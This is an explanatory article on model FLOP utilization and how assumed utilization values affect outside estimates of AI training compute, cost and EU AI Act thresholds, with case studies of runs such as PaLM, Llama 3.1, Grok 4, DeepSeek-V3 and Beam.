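# Model FLOP utilization in estimates of AI training compute

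## What model FLOP utilization measures and how it enters an estimate

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) measures how efficiently a group of computer chips trains an AI model. It compares the arithmetic that training requires with the arithmetic the chips could perform in the same time at their rated top speed. At an MFU of 40 percent, a cluster does two fifths of the work it would do if every chip ran at top speed the whole time. Engineers at Google introduced the measure in 2022 to compare training systems, and outsiders have since used it to estimate how much computation went into a model. Few developers report that total, but the number of chips and the length of the run sometimes become public. To estimate the total from those two facts, outsiders have to assume a value for MFU.

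### Peak throughput and why runs fall short of it

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Chip speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Manufacturers list a peak throughput for each chip, which is higher for number formats that use fewer bits. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many developers use for training, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives this figure by multiplying the chip's 132 processing units by the 4,096 operations each completes per clock cycle and by 1.83 billion cycles per second.

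An H100 does not reach its official peak speed even on the simplest job. When Pedersen and colleagues had one do nothing but multiply large matrices, its power and heat controls held the clock to an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, about 74 percent of the clock rate used to calculate that peak.

Training adds further losses. A chip's arithmetic units sit idle while it fetches numbers from memory, and some steps move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. NVIDIA (2026), in a blog post on measuring efficiency, cites a study of the language model BERT in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8 percent of the operations but only 61 percent of the running time. A large model also has to be spread over thousands of chips that exchange results at every step. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) reports that communication is the bottleneck for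 many of the costliest jobs on Google's own AI chips. Mistakes can also lower utilization. On one 256-GPU run at NVIDIA, removing a debugging option that had been left on raised utilization 2.5 times.

Failures also lower MFU. When a chip breaks, the run usually returns to its last saved state, called a checkpoint, and repeats the work done since. This loss can be small. The European Union's Joint Research Centre cites an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 lowered MFU by only about 1 percent.

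### The PaLM definition

The definition comes from a 2022 paper by Chowdhery and colleagues at Google on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* restates it as the observed throughput, for instance in tokens per second, divided by the throughput of a system running at 100 percent of its peak. A token is a word or a piece of one. Written out:

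MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The FLOP per token follow from the size of the model. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The full formula, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces, is 6N + 12LHQT, where N is the number of parameters and the second term covers attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The attention term grows with the number of layers (L), the number of attention heads (H), the size of each head (Q) and the length of the text (T), but it adds little for large models on texts of moderate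 length.

PaLM processed 238,300 tokens per second on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, give the chip's BF16 peak as 275 trillion FLOP/s. So:

- Required: 6 × 540 billion × 238,300 = 7.72 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Available: 6,144 × 275 trillion = 1.69 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- MFU: 45.7 percent, or slightly over 46 percent with the attention term

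The PaLM paper also calculated MFU for earlier models: 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3, 32 percent for DeepMind's Gopher, and 30 percent for Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA trained on 2,240 A100 GPUs. These values are now mostly of historical interest. Google warns that PaLM's MFU is not directly comparable with them because PaLM had an unusual design that ran two parts of each layer in parallel.

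*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) gives a higher figure for the same run, 57.8 percent "hardware FLOPs utilization". Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them. HFU includes this recomputation, which doesn't make training any faster, while MFU leaves it out. PaLM's MFU of 46 percent and HFU of 57.8 percent imply that about a fifth of the executed operations were repeats.

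Both measures differ from the "GPU utilization" that ordinary monitoring tools report. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while chips are mostly moving data. MFU drops in that situation.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Operation counting needs no information about chips. It multiplies the cost per token by the number of tokens:

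training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. It looks crude but works well when the inputs are known. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed Joint Research Centre calculation that accounts for text length. But developers often treat model size and the amount of data as trade secrets.

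A hardware-based estimate starts from the other end:

training compute = chips × time × peak throughput × utilization

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both formulas for developers who need to know whether a model crosses the compute thresholds of the EU's AI Act. Developers may use any method that is accurate to within 30 percent in their best judgment. One example takes a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50 percent utilization without giving a reason, and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission calls the last factor "GPU utilisation", which is an unfortunate term because a developer who used the reading from a monitoring dashboard could easily double the result.

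The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods for 23 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. When a developer has disclosed the inputs to both methods, dividing the operation count by chips × time × peak throughput gives the run's average MFU. Outsiders can use this calculation to obtain values for runs whose developers never stated one.

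Suppose a training run is known only to have used 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so at peak speed the cluster would have performed 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second column of the table applies three utilization values from the range that Epoch AI commonly assumes. The other two columns instead start from a known total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and use a round price of $2 per chip-hour for illustration.

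| MFU | Compute from 100,000 H100s in 90 days | H100s needed for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 130,000 | $562 million |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 97,500 | $421 million |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 78,000 | $337 million |

Assuming the wrong MFU can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on what is being estimated. If the true MFU was 30 percent and an analyst assumed 40 percent, an estimate of compute from a known cluster would be a third too high, while an estimate of the chips and money needed for a known amount of compute would be a quarter too low. A low guess is therefore not conservative in general, because it understates the compute a known cluster produced but overstates the cost of training a model whose compute is known.

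### Reading a reported MFU

A published MFU is hard to use without knowing the peak used to calculate it. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in the 8-bit format FP8. In its data sheets, NVIDIA also advertises "sparse" peaks, which are double the ordinary "dense" ones but apply only if half of the numbers in each small block are zero. A run that achieves 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip therefore has an MFU of 40 percent against the dense BF16 peak and 20 percent against either the dense FP8 or the sparse BF16 peak. Multiplying each percentage by the peak used to calculate it gives the same speed. An estimate goes wrong when someone multiplies a percentage from a BF16 run by an FP8 peak.

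Pedersen and colleagues saw how the choice of peak affects MFU in a month-long NVIDIA run on 6,144 GB200 chips. The run mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats, and the engineers switched everything to BF16 during several debugging periods. Speed per chip stayed roughly the same, but reported MFU rose because BF16 has a lower peak. For the mixed periods, the team used a blended peak, which is the total number of operations divided by the time they would take if each ran at the peak of its own format. For an H100 with half its operations in BF16 and half in FP8, the blended peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s.

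Other papers measure utilization against the BF16 peak whatever format the chips use. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, always does so. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 86.3 percent "bfloat16 model FLOP utilization" for a model trained largely in a 4-bit format. On the GB200 the 4-bit peak is four times the BF16 peak, and against a peak four times as high the same run would score about 22 percent. Hu's figure is a fair way to express a speedup over BF16 training, but it would be far too high as the utilization in a hardware-based estimate that used the 4-bit peak.

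Recomputation causes a subtler confusion, in which people report HFU as MFU. The jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined included training an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model on 256 GB200 chips. The training software reported an MFU of 26 percent, while counters on the chips indicated 34 percent. The team traced the gap to recomputation, because the run repeated the whole forward pass at each step and the software's formula left this out. Correcting the formula raised the reported value to 33 percent. Pedersen and colleagues treat this as fixing a miscalculation, which is right for checking a hardware counter. By the PaLM definition, though, the MFU was 26 percent and the corrected figure of 33 percent is the HFU.

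Under the usual way of counting, an outsider who put 33 percent into the hardware formula would overstate the compute by more than a quarter. The European Commission tells developers that they need not count recomputation, and operation counting also leaves it out. If a run repeats the entire forward pass, the hardware performs eight operations per parameter per token while the model requires six, so multiplying HFU by 0.75 gives MFU. Google converted a set of NVIDIA benchmarks this way. With partial recomputation, as in PaLM, the factor is between 0.75 and 1, and outsiders usually cannot tell where in that range it falls.

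Finally, a utilization percentage may describe the best part of a run or the whole run. Engineers tend to quote a steady-state value, measured while everything is working. The formula multiplies utilization by the full length of the run, including restarts, slow periods and work that was lost, so the correct value to use is the average over the whole run.

Wongpanich and colleagues separate the same two quantities for Google's chips. Their program goodput compares the ideal time for a program's arithmetic with the time it actually takes while running, which is close to a steady-state MFU. Their runtime goodput is the share of a job's allotted chip time that produces progress saved in a checkpoint. The average MFU for the whole run is roughly the product of the two, so a job with a program goodput of 40 percent and a runtime goodput of 90 percent would average about 36 percent.

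### Measuring utilization across fleets

Developers often do not know their own MFU, although the discussion above assumes that they do. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters and found that MFU was reported for only about 20 percent of the workloads. Their alternative, overall FLOP utilization, is calculated from the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active and the chip's clock speed relative to its maximum. It does not require a formula for the model's FLOP count. Because it includes every matrix operation the hardware executes, it is similar to HFU.

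The team compared it with software-reported MFU on 608 training jobs that ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s in the late summer of 2025. The two measures averaged almost the same, at 25.0 and 25.1 percent, but they differed much more on individual jobs. The worst cases came from errors in the software's count of operations. For example, one mixture-of-experts model compressed its data to a quarter of the original width before passing it to the experts. The software assumed full width and reported an MFU of 54 percent for a job that the counters measured at 26 percent. The corrected formula gave 18 percent. A high reported MFU for a model with a new design may therefore be the developer's mistake, and an outsider has little chance of noticing it.

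The 25 percent average does not establish a typical value for training a leading model. The jobs belonged to one research group with 26 users and 80 different configurations, and many were presumably untuned experiments. When the jobs are grouped by number of GPUs, average reported MFU ranges from 12 percent for the ten jobs on 1,536 GPUs to 40 percent for the 65 jobs on 288 GPUs. The faulty operation count for the mixture-of-experts model inflated the 40 percent figure, and the next highest average was 35 percent, for 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs. NVIDIA's December 2026 post covers far more GPU-hours, 54.8 million, and shows a similar spread. According to its summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, language-model training averaged 17.2 percent and the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40 percent. Those figures include recomputation, so a correctly counted MFU for the same jobs would be no higher.

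## The case for assuming 30 to 50 percent

Analysts who use a standard value for MFU argue that large, well-run training jobs reach similar utilization. A leading run costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer has good reason to reduce the time its chips sit idle. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) similarly argues that companies feel the cost of a big model and employ engineers who can speed up its training. But memory and network delays hold even a well-tuned run far below peak. If most large runs end up between 30 and 50 percent, an analyst who assumes 40 percent will overstate compute for those runs by at most a third or understate it by at most a fifth.

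The middle of that range has become a common choice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI's next few years, uses 40 percent to project the leading company's compute to December 2027. A rule of thumb on Vladimir Nesov's page of short posts on the forum LessWrong equates one H100 with 10²¹ FLOP per month, which is 40 percent of the chip's BF16 peak. The popularity of 40 percent is weak evidence that it is right, because its users may all have taken it from the same few sources.

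### Where the default came from

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. The team counted operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they estimated compute from the hardware and assumed a utilization, usually 33 percent for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs. They based both values on their own experience and aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

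OpenAI also applied both methods to several models as a check, and each pair of estimates implies a utilization at which the two would agree. For AlexNet, an image classifier that ran on two GPUs, the operation count was 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the hardware-based estimate was 5.0 × 10¹⁷, which implies a utilization of about 31 percent. Other runs were further from the assumed values. The implied utilization was about 23 percent for a project that trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs to search for good designs, and about 60 percent for the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2, for which OpenAI had assumed 50 percent. The original default was therefore good enough for its purpose, but the runs did not cluster tightly around it.

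Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy used lower values, 10 percent for a team that doesn't optimize hard and 25 percent for a large project that does. Epoch AI notes that these were subjective estimates.

In 2022, Epoch AI advised assuming 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. It chose the lower value for language models because they are too big for one chip and must keep sending data across a network. The measurements it had collected varied widely. Its tests of image-recognition networks on single GPUs gave 30 to 75 percent. Among large language models, one paper put GPT-3 at 25 percent, a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximize utilization reached 43 to 52 percent, and Google reported 56.5 percent for LaMDA. Some large runs were therefore already well above 30 percent when Epoch AI recommended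 that value, and it noted in its guide that the top labs were improving rapidly.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database, gives a higher range of "around 30-50%" for large distributed training runs. When a developer has not reported utilization, staff choose a value by looking at comparable models from about the same time. For Chinese developers, Epoch AI has assumed only 15 to 35 percent.

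### How Epoch AI uses the assumption

Epoch AI demonstrates the hardware-based method on ImageGPT, an image generator from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an NVIDIA GPU two generations older than the H100. Epoch AI assumes a 16-bit number format, for which the V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30 percent:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

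At 50 percent the result would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, two thirds more than at 30 percent. According to the 2022 guide, Epoch AI would normally have considered anything from 30 to 40 percent. It chose 30 percent because a V100 approaches its peak speed only if the network's dimensions suit the chip's matrix units, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they did. The low value thus partly compensated for uncertainty about which peak speed to use.

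Where it can, Epoch AI counts operations, which avoids having to assume a utilization rate. Its 2022 guide compared the two methods on a few models for which both were possible, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This suggests that the error is modest, but it is weak evidence that utilization falls between 30 and 50 percent. If an estimate assumes 30 percent and is off by a factor of 1.7, the true utilization was either 18 or 51 percent, both outside that range.

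Each entry in the database also has a confidence grade, which stands for a 90 percent interval:

- Confident: within a factor of 3
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31

An estimate still counts as Confident if only the utilization is missing. With an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 3 only if the true figure was about 13 percent, and it could never be too low by that much, because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. Other missing details can lower the rating more easily. MedBERT, a medical language model, was reported to have trained for a week on one V100, but its developers gave neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions could change the result by a factor of four, which puts the model in the Likely category. GPT-4 is Speculative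 because both the hardware and the length of the run come from secondhand reports.

For long-term trends, an error of this size matters even less. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the difference between 30 and 50 percent amounts to about four months of growth. If the assumption is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated growth rate doesn't change.

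A default utilization that is harmless in a chart of growth over several years can decide which side of a legal threshold a model lands on. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that matters under the EU's AI Act, Epoch AI puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵. It estimated this from the cost of training and a cloud provider's prices, and it labels the result low-precision. If such an estimate assumed 40 percent utilization and the true value was 36 percent, the model would fall just below the threshold.

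### Training runs in and above the band

The best-documented large run of recent years falls within the 30 to 50 percent range. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 on up to 16,384 H100s. It reported an MFU of 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384 chips, and 38 percent when it trained the model on much longer texts. MegaScale, ByteDance's system for training on very large clusters, exceeded the range in 2024, reaching 55.2 percent on 12,288 GPUs with a 175-billion-parameter model.

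Meta's percentages describe the run while it was working well. Public totals allow an estimate of the average over all the chip time. R&D World, a trade magazine, gives roughly 31 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the BF16 peak, those hours would have produced 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the operation count is 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the average was about 34 percent. It may be lower than Meta's percentages because of restarts and slow periods, or because some of the hours went to later training stages that the operation count leaves out. Either way, the average is within the 30 to 50 percent range, but closer to the lower end than Meta's figures are.

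Utilization for GPT-4 appears similar, though the evidence is weaker. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, estimates that training took 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. That cluster had a peak of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so average utilization was 40 to 44 percent. If the reported number of chips or days is wrong, this percentage would change in proportion.

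Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, measured utilization more directly, in benchmark runs across more than 2,000 H100s. According to an automated summary of this SemiAnalysis report, between January and December 2024 MFU for a model the size of GPT-3 rose from 34 to 54 percent in BF16 and from 29.5 to 39.5 percent in FP8. The hardware stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better software. These results support the claim that a developer who makes the effort can reach or exceed the 30 to 50 percent band. They also show that MFU for the same model on the same chips can rise from near the bottom of the band to above the top within a year, which makes any single default harder to justify.

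FP8 has twice the peak of BF16, but the chips used a smaller share of it. At the end of 2024, training in FP8 was therefore only about 1.5 times as fast as in BF16 (2 × 39.5 ÷ 54). An analyst who switches to the FP8 peak should also lower the assumed utilization.

There is less public evidence for 2025 and 2026. In NVIDIA's figures for its own clusters, only the best-tuned language-model runs reached 30 to 40 percent, even with recomputation included. The case for 30 to 50 percent rests mainly on runs from 2024 and earlier, from developers who chose to publish. Teams with poor utilization have less reason to publish, so the published values may be higher than is typical of other runs.

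### Utilization beside the other unknowns

Defenders of a default can also argue that more accurate values for utilization would not help much, because outsiders know so little about the other inputs. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". To turn this into compute, an analyst has to guess the exact budget, the price of chip time, the number format and the utilization. The table assumes that Anthropic used H100s, and combines the low guess for all four in one case and the high guess in the other.

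| Unknown | Low case | High case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $40 million | $80 million | 2 |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 | 2 |
| Number format | BF16 | FP8 | 2 |
| MFU | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| **Training compute** | **1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP** | **1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP** | **13** |

The compute is roughly between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates nearly the same range, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on a similar remark about its cost.

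Of the four guesses, utilization adds the least uncertainty. If Anthropic published its exact MFU, the range would shrink from a factor of 13 to 8. This overstates the benefit, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they vary independently, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3.7, and knowing the utilization would reduce it to about 3.3. The high case is also somewhat unrealistic, because it pairs FP8 with a utilization that the SemiAnalysis benchmarks reached only in BF16. With 40 percent utilization in FP8, the high estimate would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

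The same is true when the evidence is about chips instead of money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges span factors of 2.5 and 1.8, both larger than the factor of 1.7 between 30 and 50 percent utilization. The range of rental prices adds another factor of 2 to the uncertainty in the cost. Epoch AI estimated this cost directly from chip-hours, so it didn't need to assume a utilization rate.

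When even the chips are unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models with known compute and uses them to find the compute that would explain a new model's results. In tests on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. For GPT-4.5 this method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the reported hardware. Even 40,000 H100s running for 90 days would reach that total at only 21 percent of BF16 peak, and a larger cluster or longer run would imply a still lower utilization. The more likely explanation is that the benchmark estimate is too low or the reports about the cluster are wrong, but utilization well below 30 percent is also possible.

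This argument for a default is strongest when outsiders know little. Once a developer has disclosed the chip type, number format and total chip-hours, utilization is the main remaining unknown, and a more accurate value for it would make the estimate much better.

### Checking the Grok 4 estimates

Published estimates do not always state the utilization they assume. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and separately estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. The table shows the utilization these two figures imply, though the calculation is not Epoch AI's own. It does the same for Grok 3, using Epoch AI's estimate of the compute and R&D World's figure for the GPU-hours, and assuming all of those hours were on H100s.

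| Model | Training compute | H100-hours | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 million | 65% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 246 million | 57% | 29% |

If xAI trained in BF16, both runs were above the 30 to 50 percent range, and above the 54 percent that the SemiAnalysis benchmarks reached after a year of software improvements. FP8 is more plausible, since the 29 percent it implies is about where those benchmarks started in that format. Alternatively, the compute estimates may be too high or the chip-hours too low.

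Epoch AI's write-up of the Grok 4 analysis gives its assumptions about electricity, rental prices and cooling water, but no utilization value or number format. Epoch AI warns that both the compute and the chip-hours depend largely on vague public statements from xAI. One such statement may explain the high percentages. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said that the cluster behind Grok 3 was closer to 15 times as powerful as xAI's previous one. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 15 times that is 4.5 × 10²⁶, very close to its estimate for Grok 3. If the compute total came from such a multiple, it did not depend on the chip-hours, so the two figures would not necessarily imply a plausible utilization.

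At 40 percent of BF16 peak, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 percent less than the published total. Reaching the published total at that utilization would have taken about 350 million H100-hours, which would have cost $700 million at $2 per hour. The Information reports that an internal xAI memo put the company's MFU at around 11 percent over several weeks. That figure is for a company with around 500,000 GPUs, not for the Grok 4 run in particular, but it makes an average of 57 percent in BF16 harder to accept.

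## The case for assuming less, or a different value for each kind of run

Most of the runs that support a range of 30 to 50 percent trained dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and most used BF16. Many newer runs use mixture-of-experts models or 8-bit formats, and Chinese developers have had to use export-limited chips. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward, has also grown from a brief final step into a long stage of training. Each of these changes tends to lower the share of peak speed that a run achieves, which is the main argument for choosing a value to suit the run.

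### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently than dense ones. Their layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel between chips. Each expert sees only some of the tokens, which makes the matrix multiplications smaller. If the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, the chips that hold the less-used experts have to wait.

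The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model under these conditions on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules. The H800 has the same peak speed but slower connections to other chips. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800-hours. That is enough to calculate the MFU:

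- Required: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Available at the BF16 peak: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 9.48 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Available at the FP8 peak: 1.90 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- MFU: 35 percent of the BF16 peak, or 17 percent of the FP8 peak

DeepSeek trained in a mixture of FP8 and higher-precision formats, so a blended peak would give a value between the two. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would have overestimated the compute by only 15 percent with the BF16 peak, but would have gotten 2.3 times the true figure with the FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore strong evidence against applying the usual range to FP8 peaks, but only weak evidence against using it with BF16 peaks.

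Even 35 percent may be slightly too high. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total. The total may therefore have been calculated from the normal training speed, leaving out restarts. DeepSeek also put unusual effort into the run, designing a schedule that overlaps most communication with computation and writing its own code for sending tokens between servers. Other developers with H800s may have had lower utilization.

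### Beam, a BF16 run at 21 percent

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady-state MFU of 21 percent for the pretraining of Beam, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Number formats cannot explain the low MFU, because Reflection trained Beam mainly in BF16 and calculated MFU against the BF16 peak of NVIDIA's B300 chip, which is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The average over all executed steps was 18 percent, because the run took time to return to full speed after a restart. Reflection counted 103 recoveries, and it typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of normal MFU.

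A hardware-based estimate needs the average MFU over the whole run, not either of these percentages. Only 77 percent of the run's 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept. The rest went to failures, repeated work and 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for something else. The operation count for 23.8 trillion tokens is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while 6,144 chips running at peak for 21.9 days would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵, so the average MFU was about 13 percent. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates and assumed 40 percent would have estimated 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times the operation count and just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

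A newer chip can do more useful work per second than an older one even at a lower MFU, because its theoretical peak is higher. Each of Reflection's chips did 473 trillion useful operations per second at 21 percent MFU, while each of Meta's H100s did about 405 trillion at 41 percent when training Llama 3.1 405B.

It is unclear how well Beam represents other runs. It was Reflection's first open-weight model, and fixes late in pretraining raised the share of productive time to 92 percent for the last fifth of the steps. But those fixes mostly addressed interruptions, and even without any interruptions, the run's utilization would have been 21 percent, well below the usual range.

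Utilization was lower still in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and RL in which Beam learned to handle longer texts. Reflection reports a median of 13.7 percent for texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent for texts of up to 512,000. Part of this drop comes from Reflection's formula, which leaves out attention. Attention made up about 2 percent of the operations in pretraining but takes a larger share with texts this long.

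### Why reinforcement learning uses chips poorly

In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters again each time.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and each parameter occupies two bytes in BF16, so a chip writing one answer at a time does about one operation for each byte it reads. The newest NVIDIA chips in Reflection's cluster can read about 8 trillion bytes and perform 2,250 trillion operations per second, or about 280 operations per byte. By this rough calculation, a chip writing one answer at a time would run at less than 0.4 percent of its peak.

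Developers reduce this problem by generating many answers at once, so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. A dense model would need about 280 simultaneous answers to keep the arithmetic units busy. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more, since each expert works on only some of the answers. Memory limits this approach because the chips must store intermediate results for every token of every answer and read them again for each new token. Long answers therefore leave less room for others.

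RL for agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line, adds other delays. Reflection's system keeps memory reserved for an answer while the model waits for a tool to finish. The chips that update the model need a supply of finished answers. In Beam's RL stage, those chips also spent time on recomputation, which MFU doesn't count.

The RL stage used to be too short for any of this to affect an estimate. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, including RL, took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. Beam's main RL campaign ran on about 10,500 chips for around four weeks and used more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining. Roughly four fifths of those chips were generating text.

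Reflection reports no MFU for this stage, and the compute estimate depends heavily on the value assumed. At peak speed in BF16, the chips would have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL would have added 6 × 10²³ FLOP to Beam's training compute at 1 percent utilization, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 20 percent. The total for pretraining and RL could therefore be from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the pretraining value of 40 percent to the RL stage would give 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL alone.

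### The cost of training at MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI's lower range for Chinese developers comes from a study of research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, wanted to know how much of an AI company's research budget goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in Hong Kong. Epoch AI's database had compute estimates for most of their models, which Denain and Wu converted into dollars:

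cost = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), they assumed an MFU of 0.15 to 0.35. They went below the database's default because they assumed the companies used H800s, which they say have less memory bandwidth and slower connections than H100s. This reasoning is based on the hardware, not on measurements of either company's runs. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on the same type of chip, and its MFU is at the very top of their range if measured against the BF16 peak. But that run used FP8, which made it faster than it would have been in BF16. If the speedup was about 1.5 times, as in the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, DeepSeek's MFU in BF16 would have been about 0.23, near the middle of the range.

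For RL, Denain and Wu give a range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail. They do not explain the difference. The table shows the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP under each range, using the H800's BF16 peak and a price of $2 per hour.

| Kind of training | MFU | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.35 to 0.15 | $1.6 million to $3.7 million |
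| RL, main text | 0.20 to 0.05 | $2.8 million to $11 million |
| RL, appendix | 0.10 to 0.01 | $5.6 million to $56 million |

At the usual 40 percent utilization, the same compute would cost $1.4 million. For a model with a long RL stage, the difference between the two RL ranges could matter more than the full width of the pretraining range.

Denain and Wu carried these uncertainties through to the result with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew an MFU, a price between roughly $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour, and a compute value for any model whose compute they did not know well. The ends of each range mark the 10th and 90th percentiles, so some draws fell outside. They applied the same MFU and price to all models in a round, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens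 the final range, because a low MFU raises the estimated cost of every model at once, whereas errors from separate draws for each model would have partly canceled out.

The results put final training runs at 22.6 percent of research computing costs for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the company's video models, whose compute is uncertain, and falls to 12.2 percent without them.

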